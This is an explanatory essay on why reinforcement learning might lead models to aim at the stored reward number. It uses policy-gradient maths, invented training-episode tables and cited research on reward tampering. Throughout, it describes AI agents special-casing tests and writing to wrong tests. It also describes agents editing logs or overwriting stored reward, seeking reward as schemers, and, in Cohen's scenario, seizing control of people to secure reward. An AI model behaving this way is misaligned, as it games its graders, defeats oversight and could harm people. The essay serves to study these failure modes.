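# Why only the signal closest to reinforcement fits every training episode

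## Reward, reinforcement and the four candidate targets

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to late nineteenth-century experimental psychology and to researchers such as Thorndike and Skinner, who taught cats, pigeons and other animals to unlock boxes and play games using only rewards and punishments. AI developers now apply reinforcement learning to large language models after first training them to predict text.

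When a training run goes well, four things are true at once: the software works, the people responsible for it would approve of it, the tests pass, and the number 1 is stored in the training system's memory. A model that reliably brings about one of these brings about nearly all of them, so a good record does not reveal which one it aims at. According to one argument, the record still favours the number in memory, because only that number agrees with what training reinforced on every episode. A system that learns from enough episodes would therefore come to aim at that number, or at something very close to it.

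### One episode, one update

An *episode* is one training attempt at a task. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Its episode starts with a request, such as to fix a date bug in a library, and ends when the agent submits its changes. The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that turns inputs into actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given everything so far. In the standard case for language models, the training system assigns a single number, the *reward*, at the end of the episode. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the episode's actions more or less likely in future. This adjustment is called *reinforcement*.

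In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "reward" to mean whatever feedback signal the training process calculates its changes to the model from. In everyday speech a reward is something pleasant that somebody receives, but the technical term doesn't imply that the model enjoys the signal or even sees it.

The simplest rule for turning reward into a weight change belongs to the family of *policy-gradient* methods. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material, gives the idea in one sentence: actions that tend to bring in more reward become more probable, and actions that tend to bring in less become rarer. As a formula, close to the one that opens the chapter on the subject by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it reads:

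change in weights = α × R × ∇ log π(actions | task)

Here π(actions | task) is the probability the policy gave to the actions it took, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the reward and α is a small step size. So the algorithm raises the log-probability of those actions in proportion to the reward, and lowers it if the reward is negative.

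A toy case shows the size of the thing. Suppose a single weight governs one choice, between repairing a function properly and special-casing the one input that the tests check, with the probability of special-casing a logistic function of that weight. The agent special-cases with probability 0.2. On this episode it does so, the tests pass, and R is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the rule lifts the probability of special-casing to about 0.27. With R at −1 the probability would have dropped to about 0.14, and with R at 0 it would have stayed where it was. No term in the calculation stands for the developers' dislike of the trick. (The trick is an instance of *reward hacking*: getting high reward by a route the developers did not intend. It need not involve any thought about reward.)

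The absence of such a term follows from the derivation. The developer wants weights that make the average reward high. That average is the sum, over every course τ an episode could take, of its probability p(τ) times its reward R(τ). Changing the weights changes the probabilities. Since ∇p equals p × ∇ log p, the gradient of the average reward equals the average of R(τ) × ∇ log p(τ), which the algorithm can estimate by running episodes. log p(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the starting task, the model's actions, and the environment's responses, such as what the compiler prints. Only the part for the model's actions depends on the weights, so the gradients of the other two are zero.

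The algorithm needs the actions and R, but no description of the compiler, the tests, the reviewer or the eventual user. In its simplest form, it assigns credit crudely, giving every action in the episode the same multiplier whether the action was a clever edit or a pointless detour. Working systems refine the rule, mostly by replacing R with an *advantage* (roughly, R minus an average) and by using clipping to limit how far one batch of episodes can move the policy.

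### From working software to a change in the weights

Between what the developers of a coding agent want and the change in its weights there are several stages:

intended outcome → human approval → grader verdict → stored reward → weight update

The *intended outcome* is working software. *Human approval* is what the people responsible would say about the work if they looked at it. The *grader verdict* is the judgment of whatever scores the work. Here that is a test suite plus a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate the work. The *stored reward* is the number in memory that the training algorithm reads. Stages closer to the weight update are called *proximal*, and stages further from it are called *distal*. On most episodes, no person looks at the work. Approval is then hypothetical, and the arrow from it to the verdict means that the developers built the grader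 to agree with what people would have said.

Approval differs from the intended outcome whenever a reviewer misses something. For example, a reviewer can approve a well-written patch that loses the records of every customer born on 29 February. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) gives broader examples. Evaluators who are wrong about a fact will score the false answer above the true one. People also tend to underweight rare disasters, so a model that runs a supply chain could win approval for improving day-to-day efficiency while making the chain more fragile in a shortage.

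*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the research group METR, found a substantial gap between approval and the verdict. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to how current models perform. It also comes from a benchmark rather than a training run, and a grader with a reward model added might do better than tests alone.

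Graders can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. A correct solution that takes a different approach then fails.

Software has to turn the verdict into a stored reward, a step that is mostly routine but can go wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this component as an implemented reward function, a program that converts information about the state of the world into the number that the agent receives. That number can differ from the verdict by accident, for example if the tests pass but the process that should record the pass runs out of time and leaves a default value of 0 in memory. An agent that seeks reward could also cause a mismatch deliberately by rewriting the program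 or its output, and the paper focuses more on this case.

Last, a stored reward can fail to move the weights in the expected direction. If all eight attempts at an easy task receive a reward of 1, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward computes 0 for each attempt, so none of the successes is reinforced.

### What it takes to have a goal

Saying that a model "aims at" one of these stages requires a definition of aiming, preferably one that does not assume a human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held philosophical theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. By the same definition, a model has X as a goal if it is disposed to choose actions that it expects to bring X about. Rival theories require more, such as a disposition to take pleasure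 in X, but the argument about reward does not depend on whether a model feels anything.

Without the part about expectation, every tic would count as a desire. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman with a stutter would turn out to want to stutter. Language models have plenty of tics, and a model that always closes its brackets may have no goal concerning brackets. Psychologists draw a similar line between habits, which are rigid, and goal-directed behaviour, which responds to outcomes. The practical way to tell them apart is to change which action best achieves the outcome. A model with the goal of passing the tests will tend to edit the test file once it learns that this is now the surest way to pass, while a model with an ingrained habit of careful repair will carry on repairing.

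The definition is still a bit loose. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. He does what he expects will cause a double fault, even though he does not want one. So a single strange episode is weak evidence of a goal, and a pattern that persists across many different routes to the same outcome is much better evidence.

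Ordinary success therefore shows very little about which target an agent has. The informative episodes are those in which agents with different targets would act differently. Suppose a test mistakenly requires a calendar function to give April 31 days, and the agent can see the mistake. An agent that aims at working software writes 30 and reports the faulty test, while one that aims at the verdict writes 31. The two may behave identically on every episode with sound tests. Distinguishing an agent that aims at the verdict from one that aims at the stored reward takes a more unusual situation, such as one in which the agent has write access to the place where the reward is stored.

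A *reward-seeker* is a model that chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward. It may seek reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Carlsmith distinguishes "reward-on-the-episode seekers", which seek reward for its own sake, from "schemers", which seek it during training as a way of gaining power later.

### The argument in steps

Cotra's essay gives the closest thing to a standard version of the argument. It contrasts straightforward honesty with "playing the training game", which means making one's behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people who control the reward, even when that conflicts with what they intend. Because evaluators make systematic errors, playing the training game gets more reward than honesty. Honesty can at best match it, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could realise that deceit would increase its reward.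 Cotra's conclusion is about the model's strategy and leaves open the motive behind it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that must work out its goal from its observations. When people send it a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". This result applies to an agent that weighs hypotheses, and it is an open question whether repeated small changes to a network's weights amount to anything similar.

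Spelled out, with the check that each step has to survive, the argument runs:

1. Every link from the intended outcome to the stored reward is noisy. Over enough episodes the outcome, the approval and the verdict will each disagree with the stored reward somewhere. Counting *mismatch episodes*, those on which a target and the actual reinforcement disagree, tests this for each target.
2. The weight update reads the stored reward directly. For anyone who knows the actions and the stored reward, news about the verdict, the approval or the outcome adds nothing to a prediction of the weight change. In statistical language, the stored reward *screens off* the rest. The check is to look at what real algorithms do to the number on its way to the weights, and whether some quantity even nearer to the update fits better.
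3. So only the stored reward matches reinforcement throughout. This needs the further assumption that no rival fits equally well. The search for rivals covers contrived goals, including those whose content changes on a date that never arrives in training.
4. Training favours goals that match reinforcement over goals that sometimes miss. To test this, one has to ask whether pursuing a target in fact earns reinforcement, what changes when developers catch a grading error and correct it, and which goal training selects when several fit.
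5. So a capable enough model will come to aim at the stored reward, or at something very near it. Against this stands the researcher Alex Turner's objection that reward shapes a policy without thereby becoming something the policy wants. Evidence comes from humans, whose brains also learn from a reward-like signal, and from experiments that pull the targets apart in trained models.

The step most likely to be wrong is the claim about what training favours. It is close to true by construction that the update uses the stored reward, and the METR result alone makes it hard to deny that graders are noisy. The claim of noise needs only one mismatch per target somewhere in the run. For training to favour one goal over another, the mismatches must be common enough, and recognisable enough to the model, to push its weights somewhere they would not otherwise have gone. The argument also shifts from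 a property of recorded figures, that they match reinforcement, to a property of the model, what it aims at.

### Ten thousand invented episodes

An imaginary training run makes the column of figures concrete. A coding agent attempts 10,000 tasks, and each attempt passes or fails under each of the four targets. The grader passes an attempt if all the tests pass and the reward model's score clears a threshold. The training system then stores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and applies the simplest policy-gradient rule, so that a 1 reinforces the episode's actions and a 0 leaves the weights alone. Every figure in the example is illustrative and measures no real system. Six of the episodes might look like this:

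| Episode | What happened | Software works | People would approve | Grader passes it | Stored reward | Actions reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Clean, correct repair | yes | yes | yes | 1 | yes |
| 340 | Leap-day bug that a reviewer would miss | no | yes | yes | 1 | yes |
| 2,718 | Agent special-cases the tested input | no | no | yes | 1 | yes |
| 5,006 | Correct repair, over-strict test | yes | yes | no | 0 | no |
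| 8,191 | Correct repair, crash before the pass reaches memory | yes | yes | yes | 0 | no |
| 9,404 | Broken code | no | no | no | 0 | no |

All the columns agree on most of the 10,000 episodes, including episodes 12 and 9,404. The simplest rule makes the last two columns agree in every row, but an algorithm that subtracted averages would make them differ in some. The training system produces the verdict, the stored reward and the weight change as it runs. Nobody records whether the software works or whether people would approve of it unless someone later opens the code and checks.

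## Counting the episodes on which each target fails

Suppose an auditor reads the code from all 10,000 episodes and fills in the two missing columns. Any of the other columns can then be used to predict the last one, which records whether the algorithm reinforced the actions. For instance, someone who can see only whether the software works will predict reinforcement in just the episodes where it works. Read as a claim about prediction, the argument is that only the stored reward predicts the last column correctly in every episode. This is weaker than the claim about goals and much easier to check.

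### A magic box and a camera

Cohen and colleagues start from a case with no faulty grading, which Cohen describes in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always correct about how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. People want an AI to improve the world, so they have it learn which actions raise the number. To get the number into the agent's computer, they point a camera at the box, run text-recognition software on the picture, and give the agent the result as its reward.

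The agent tries to work out from its past rewards what they depend on. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays. The *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Other hypotheses are possible, such as that reward equals the number that travels down the wire after the software has read the picture. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the displayed and recorded numbers have always been the same, and both the distal and proximal hypotheses fit the agent's whole history.

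In an article for general readers in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent could separate its reward from the number on the box by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1 and can no longer believe that its rewards have always matched the box.

The test could not have refuted the proximal hypothesis. Reward reaches the agent through the camera, so while the equipment works, reward can't differ from what the camera recorded. If the software misread a digit, that would refute the camera hypothesis, but only in favour of a signal even closer to reinforcement, such as the number on the wire. The agent can therefore never rule out that the sending of the reward was what mattered.

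Whether an agent would bother to run the test is another matter. The full argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands when information is worth paying for.
3. It does not start out with a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
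5. With a rich enough choice of actions, it could probably gain enough power to secure its own reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the experiment. The last two concern what happens afterwards, when the surest way to keep a 1 in front of the camera is to take control of everything that might interfere, including people. These two make the paper alarming, but they don't affect which hypothesis fits the rewards.

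Cohen justifies the first assumption by pointing out that some tasks require it. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games can only do well if it spends the early attempts finding out what earns reward. The second and fourth assumptions depend on how much the agent could gain from a test and how much it could lose. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 rewards still to come, and holding up a card marked 1 would lose it at most one reward of 0.6 if the distal hypothesis is right. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the card raises every reward by 0.4, for a total gain of 400. The test is therefore worth running unless the agent thinks the distal hypothesis is more than about 670 times as likely as the proximal one. With only five rewards to come, the gain shrinks to 2 and the threshold to about three, so Cohen expects very short-sighted agents not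 to behave this way.

The argument seems to depend mostly on the third assumption, and Cohen accepts that it fails for some agents. For a program that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. A rational chess player would never use a move to test the longer theory. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras can add the proximal hypothesis with little extra complexity. A coding agent is the second kind, because much of its work is reading tests, logs and configuration files.

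An interviewer asks whether the designers could show the agent the paper trick during training and tell it that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagines a button that the designers press to mark a reward as wrong. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button", which still fits every episode and is only slightly longer. Enough measures like this might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like to see people try.

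### From 0 mismatches to 305

A language model that gets one reward at the end of each episode can't run a test and see the result, because its part in the episode is over before the reward arrives. But training runs produce such tests by accident, as in episode 2,718, where the algorithm reinforced special-casing.

In the imaginary run, 200 episodes have a bug that a reviewer would miss, as in episode 340. In another 100, the grader passes work that people would reject or fails work that they would approve, as in episodes 2,718 and 5,006. In five more, a crash loses a passing verdict before it reaches memory, as in episode 8,191. No episode has more than one of these faults, so the stored reward differs from reinforcement on 0 episodes, the verdict on 5, approval on 105 and the intended outcome on 305.

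If each hypothesis is that its column matches reinforcement without exception, a single mismatch refutes it, and only the stored reward remains. This standard is harsh, because five crashes would be enough to reject "the algorithm reinforces whatever the grader passes", which most engineers would call a good description of the system. It is fairer to allow each hypothesis some errors and compare how probable the observed results are under each one.

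Suppose a hypothesis mismatches on a fraction e of m episodes, and that it allows for errors at exactly that rate. It gives probability 1 − e to each agreement and e to each mismatch. Multiplying these over the whole run gives the probability of the record, which is usually a tiny number, so it is easier to take its logarithm to base 2 and drop the minus sign. The result, which Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, use for classifiers in general, is:

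cost in bits = m × H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For the verdict, e is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Each of the five mismatches takes log₂(1/0.0005), or about 10.97 bits, for a subtotal of 54.8 bits. Each of the 9,995 agreements takes log₂(1/0.9995), or about 0.0007 bits, which adds 7.2 bits. The total is 62 bits. The same calculation gives about 841 bits for approval and 1,969 for the intended outcome. The stored reward has no mismatches, so it needs no bits.

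Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so ten bits turn even odds into about a thousand to one. Someone who began with no preference between the verdict and the stored reward should, after reading the record, favour the stored reward by 2⁶² to one, or about five billion billion to one.

These figures assume that errors are equally likely on every episode, but real errors cluster. If all 200 of the bugs that reviewers miss occurred in the 1,000 tasks that involve dates, and the other 105 mismatches occurred elsewhere, a hypothesis with one error rate for date tasks and another for the rest would need about 1,547 bits instead of 1,969. Understanding better where graders and reviewers go wrong therefore reduces the intended outcome's disadvantage. Grünwald and Langford give a stronger reason for caution by constructing a problem in which errors don't follow the assumed pattern. The best available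 classifier for that problem is wrong 20% of the time, but standard Bayesian methods can settle on one that is wrong nearly 36% of the time, however much data they get. The bits are best read as a rough measure of how strongly the record favours one target over another.

### Why information is lost along the chain

The order of the four counts follows from the shape of the chain. The weight update depends on the verdict only through the stored reward, on approval only through the verdict, and so on. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, give an exact definition of the screening off that results. Q screens off P from R when:

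Pr(R | Q and P) = Pr(R | Q), and Pr(R | not-Q and P) = Pr(R | not-Q)

Here Q could be "the stored reward is 1", P "the software works" and R "the algorithm reinforces the actions".

*Mutual information*, written I(X; U), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about U. Let U be whether the algorithm reinforces an episode's actions. If the stages form a single chain with no side paths, then:

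I(outcome; U) ≤ I(approval; U) ≤ I(verdict; U) ≤ I(stored reward; U)

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*. Because the verdict screens off approval, knowing both is no more informative about U than knowing the verdict alone, and at least as informative as knowing approval alone. So approval alone is at most as informative as the verdict alone, and the same reasoning applies at each of the other links.

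If the algorithm reinforces half the episodes and errors are split evenly between reinforced and unreinforced episodes, then at the example's mismatch rates the stored reward carries 1 bit of information per episode about reinforcement, the verdict 0.994, approval 0.916 and the intended outcome 0.803. Each signal's shortfall from 1 bit is the number of bits found for it in the previous calculation, divided by 10,000.

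The inequality is about information, and a column can be informative without matching reinforcement. A grader that was always wrong would predict reinforcement perfectly if you reversed its verdicts. But if each stage's passes and fails are both right more often than not, moving away from the update can't reduce the expected number of mismatches either.

Side paths can change this ranking. Suppose slow code passes the tests but often makes the process that records the result time out. A reviewer would object to slow code, so approval carries some information about the stored reward that the verdict lacks, and could even predict it better. Such a path can change the order of the outcome, approval and the verdict, but the stored reward stays first because everything still passes through memory before reaching the weights.

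That requires something to reach the weights by another route. Suppose customers born on 29 February complain that their records have vanished, and the developers discard the latest version of the model and return to an earlier one. The intended outcome has then affected the final weights without going through the stored reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a related remedy, giving the agent richer data so that it does not have to rely on one faulty signal, and find that this can sometimes completely resolve systematic sensory errors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out, however, that a causal diagram can rule out an influence where a path is missing but cannot show that an existing path has one. How much the route through the developers matters depends on how many errors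 they catch and what they do about them.

Philosophers of mind call the trouble that this pattern causes the *distality problem*. A dog causes a state of someone's retina, which causes the belief that there is a dog. The retinal state screens off the dog from the belief, so by a purely statistical test it looks like the better match. Yet the belief is about the dog. Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories that try to read the content of a belief off its probabilistic and causal relations, along with 240 combinations of them. Some can give the right answer about the dog and the retina. But none can do that and also treat taking a distant fox for a dog as a mistake, rather than as a correct belief about "a dog or a distant fox". The parallel with reward is imperfect, because the causal chain in training leads to a change in the weights, not to a belief. Still, the problem counts against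 quickly inferring that a model's goal is about whichever variable fits best.

### Five crashes, and then none

Only five crashes distinguish the stored reward from the verdict; the two columns are identical on every other episode. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the first crash provides about 15 bits of evidence and all five provide 62. But the crashes come from an engineering fault unrelated to the tasks, so a team with more reliable logging might never see one. A longer run adds little evidence unless it brings more crashes, since five crashes in a million episodes would provide only about 95 bits. Because the crash in episode 8,191 came after the agent's last action, the agent may have been unable to tell that episode from an ordinary success.

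The case against the intended outcome is much stronger, because graders and reviewers make mistakes during ordinary work. For many purposes this is the case that matters, since a model that aimed at the verdict would special-case tests just as readily as one that aimed at the stored reward.

If the graders are perfect, the reviewers miss nothing and no process crashes, all four targets have 0 mismatches and require 0 bits. Another million such episodes would leave them tied. The magic box is in this situation until somebody covers the camera. Perfect grading therefore removes the evidence against the intended outcome without providing any for it.

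Ties of this kind aren't limited to reward. In another example from the interview, a video game's goal is to reach a star that always happens to be on the right-hand side of the screen. "Reach the star" and "go right" fit every level equally well, and a player trained on those levels may keep going right when the star is elsewhere.

Everitt and colleagues prove a more general result about how little an agent can learn from observed rewards without further assumptions. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* turns it into the reward that the agent observes. If any true reward function is replaced by one minus itself, and the corruption function is changed to undo the swap, the agent observes exactly the same rewards, but everything that was good is now bad. No policy can do well in both worlds. If a policy's loss is how much less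 true reward it gets than the best policy for that world, then every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false, but as far as it can tell, it's just as possible that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

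The formula for bits has the same weakness. H(e) is the same for error rates of 3% and 97%, so "the algorithm reinforces broken software" gets the same score as "the algorithm reinforces working software", unless one assumes in advance that a hypothesis is right more often than wrong. Everitt and colleagues get further by making assumptions of this sort, for instance that some states are known to be free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. However, their agents that try to compensate for corruption are built to seek the true reward, and the policy-gradient rule has no term for the true reward.

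### How big a head start would be enough

When two targets fit the record equally well, a prior preference of even one bit decides between them, but when one fits better, a preference for the other has to be as large as the gap in fit. Grünwald and Langford describe a standard method for weighing preference against fit, which adds the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis to the number needed to describe its errors and picks the lowest total. Listing the five episodes on which the verdict fails takes about 60 bits, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five episodes out of 10,000. Listing all 305 failures of the intended outcome takes about 1,963 bits. The target "working software, except on the following 305 occasions" fits the record perfectly, but listing the exceptions lengthens its description by almost exactly as much as it gains in fit.

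By the usual convention, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so the head start that would cancel each gap can be expressed as odds or as a length of plain text at 8 bits per character. The last column gives the number of episodes, at the same error rate, that the stored reward would need to catch up with a target that starts 1,000 bits ahead.

| Target | Bits behind stored reward | Prior odds that would cancel the gap | Equivalent length of text | Episodes to overcome a 1,000-bit head start |
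|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader verdict | 62 | 5 × 10¹⁸ to 1 | 8 characters | 161,000 |
| Human approval | 841 | 10²⁵³ to 1 | 105 characters | 11,900 |
| Intended outcome | 1,969 | 10⁵⁹³ to 1 | 246 characters | 5,100 |

These gaps look hopeless as odds but are small as differences in length, since 246 characters is a couple of sentences. "Working software" could plausibly be simpler than "the number that the training system stores at the end of the episode" by that much, or the difference could run the other way for a model trained on a lot of text about how developers train models. The size and direction of the difference depend on what is simple for real networks, which is not the same as what is short in English.

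If mismatches keep occurring at the same rate, the gap grows with every batch of episodes, so a fixed head start only delays the stored reward. If developers improve their graders during training, the gap may stop growing before it cancels the head start.

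## Checking whether pursuing a target earns reinforcement

Counting mismatches tests how well each target predicts reward. That suits Cohen's idealised agent, which forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and acts on them. Policy-gradient training doesn't require the model to form such hypotheses or predict its reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, the model could memorise a table of good actions for every training task without ever representing reward.

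The fourth step of the argument, that training favours goals which match reinforcement, therefore needs a different test. *Predictive fit* is how well a target's column matches the reinforcement that the algorithm actually gave. *Behavioural fitness* is how strongly training reinforces a goal because of the actions that goal leads to. An auditor can measure predictive fit from a finished run, but behavioural fitness depends partly on actions the agent never took.

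### Mismatches that cost nothing

In 200 of the 10,000 imaginary episodes, the software had a bug like the leap-day one in episode 340, and the algorithm reinforced the work anyway. The intended outcome, working software, therefore fails to predict reinforcement in these episodes. But an agent pursuing working software would not have lost any reinforcement in them. If it had spotted the bug, it would have fixed it, and the fixed code would have passed too.

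An agent that aims at working software can also miss out on reward in episodes that show no mismatch. In episode 9,404, the code was broken, the tests failed and every column agreed. If special-casing the tested input would have made the code pass, an agent that aimed at the verdict would have earned a reward that the agent aiming at working software missed.

The table below adds more invented figures to the example. It compares two equally able agents. One cares only whether the software works, and the other aims at the grader's verdict and can read the tests.

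| Kind of episode | Number | Wrong predictions by "software works" | Rewards lost by pursuing only working software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug that a reviewer would miss | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Special-cased, though an honest repair was within reach | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Special-cased, with no honest repair within reach | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct repair, over-strict test | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Crash before the pass reaches memory | 5 | 5 | 0 |
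| Broken code that could have passed by special-casing | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 455 | 305 | 205 |

Only 55 episodes count towards both totals. The verdict and the stored reward also compare differently on this test. The five crashes make the stored reward a better predictor than the verdict by 62 bits, but an agent pursuing the stored reward would have lost the same five rewards as one pursuing the verdict, because it could not foresee the crashes. The two goals earn the same reinforcement unless the agent can influence the recording process.

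### Goals on a causal graph

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) turns this way of thinking into a general method. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, any computation inside the model that influences its actions. One example is a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish whenever its rubbish detector fires near the centre of its view. A pattern's *influence* is how much the model's actions depend on it, and a pattern is selected when its influence increases.

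One way to put a number on influence is to remove the pattern and measure how far the action probabilities move. If p(a) is the probability of action a in the intact model and q(a) its probability with the pattern removed, then:

influence = sum over actions of q(a) × log₂(q(a)/p(a))

Suppose that removing a pattern would cut the chance of special-casing from 0.20 to 0.05. The pattern's influence in that situation is 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.80), or about 0.14 bits. If training raises the chance to 0.50 with the pattern in place, but the chance without it is still 0.05, the influence grows to about 0.71 bits. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the measure only as an illustration, since it isn't clear that deleting some weights removes a distinct pattern.

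They use *motivation* to mean a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result X. This is looser than the definition of a goal used so far. It includes even a preference for closing every open bracket, and it doesn't require the network to have separate parts for beliefs and desires.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a reward model's score. The main line of its causal graph runs:

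actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward used in training → influence in deployment → later consequences

*Deployment* is the period in which the model does real work. The arrow from reward to influence represents reinforcement, which strengthens the rewarded actions and the patterns that favoured them. To find a goal's fitness, we work out what an agent with that goal would do, then follow the arrows to see how much influence those actions would gain for the goal. We can often take a shortcut by putting the goal itself on the graph and asking what else would change if a competent agent achieved it.

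On this graph, an agent's actions affect its influence only through reward, so an agent that gets as much reward as possible is also as fit as possible. Agents with other goals can be equally fit. These include goals closer to the update than reward is, long-term goals that require influence as a means, and well-tuned mixtures of narrow goals.

Many goals that are not causes of reward can also do well, because "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", as Mallen and Shlegeris put it. Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a related mathematical result for language models trained on several objectives combined into one score. To a first approximation, a small training step improves an objective if that objective's reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, and harms it if the covariance is negative. The result extends to the clipped updates that working systems use.

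Such a correlation can change sign during training. Suppose that 60% of an agent's attempts produce software that works and passes, 10% work but fail, 10% pass without working, and 20% do neither. The covariance between working and passing is 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.11, so training on passes also produces more working software. Now suppose the agent usually passes by special-casing. 10% of attempts work and pass, 10% work but fail, 60% pass without working, and 20% do neither. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.70, or −0.04, so the same training now produces less working software. The law describes only what the model produces, not what it aims at, but it implies that a correlation measured early in training can be a poor predictor of what happens once the agent has found new ways to score.

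### The number in the log file

Training systems usually keep a log for engineers to read. Suppose that the reward for each episode goes into the log as well as into the memory that the algorithm uses, and that an agent's goal is to make the logged number as high as possible. The logged number shares its causes with the real reward but has no effect on the weights:

tests passed and reward-model score → reward used in training → influence in deployment

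tests passed and reward-model score → number in the log

As long as the agent can't access the log, it can raise the logged number only by doing well on the tests and with the reward model. That also raises the reward used in training, so the goal of raising the logged number is as fit as seeking reward itself.

Suppose the agent can edit the log. The easiest way for it to get a high number is to type one in, which doesn't change the reward used in training. Once it has done this, it has no further reason to fix code.

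Suppose each pass is worth 1 and the agent passes 70% of the time when it does the work. On one task in ten, it gets into the log instead, writes a 1, and submits nothing useful. The average in the log rises from 0.70 to 0.73, while the average reward used in training falls from 0.70 to 0.63. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward, each edited episode counts as −0.63 and each honest pass as +0.37, so training pushes against whatever led the agent to edit the log.

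Before the agent got into the log, the logged number and the stored reward were equal on every episode, so both had zero mismatches. But even then, a capable agent would have got different results from trying to raise one than from trying to raise the other. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore require that the correlation between a goal and selection be robust to the AI's own optimisation, meaning that when the agent acts to achieve the goal, its actions must increase its later influence.

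Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the opposite case. An agent that seeks the reward actually used to update the weights would overwrite that number if it found a bug that let it, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low reward. The algorithm would then reinforce the overwriting. So the same increase in access that makes one goal unfit can make the other easier to achieve, even though the two had identical records.

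Human approval can fail in the same way as the logged number. An agent might learn to write summaries that charm a reviewer, but if the grader runs the code and ignores the summaries, they would raise approval without raising reward. If the reward model also reads the summaries, they may raise reward too. The fitness of seeking approval therefore depends on what the agent can do and what the grader looks at, neither of which appears in a count of past mismatches.

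This supports the stored reward better than the bit counts did. The stored reward stays correlated with reinforcement however the agent raises it, provided the algorithm reads the number the agent raises. But training can distinguish the stored reward from another target only if the agent gets a chance to raise one without the other during training. If the agent first gets write access to a log after its weights are fixed, the goal of raising the logged number will have been perfectly fit throughout training.

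### When a test is wrong

The intended outcome comes before reward, as one of its causes. Working software usually passes the tests, so wanting software to work is usually a good way to earn reinforcement. That motivation falls short wherever the grader is wrong. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, an agent motivated only to pass the correct test cases could earn more reinforcement by also passing the erroneous ones and by scoring higher with the reward model.

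The faulty calendar test requires April to have 31 days, and the penalty for writing 30 depends on how the grader combines test results. If the suite has 20 equally weighted tests and reward is the fraction passed, the honest agent gets 0.95 and the agent that writes 31 gets 1. Under the all-or-nothing grader of the imaginary run, the honest agent gets 0 and the other still gets 1, so the average push towards the wrong answer is 20 times stronger.

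Even that push takes effect only when the agent sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a single weight governs whether the agent gives a faulty test what it demands, and that training uses the earlier toy rule, with a step size of 0.5 and a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. Refusals leave the weight unchanged, so the agent has to stumble on the trick before the algorithm can reinforce it. These are the average numbers of episodes before the agent is at least as likely to comply as to refuse:

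| Initial chance of complying | Faulty-test episodes needed | Total episodes, with 40 faulty tests in every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 268 | 67,000 |
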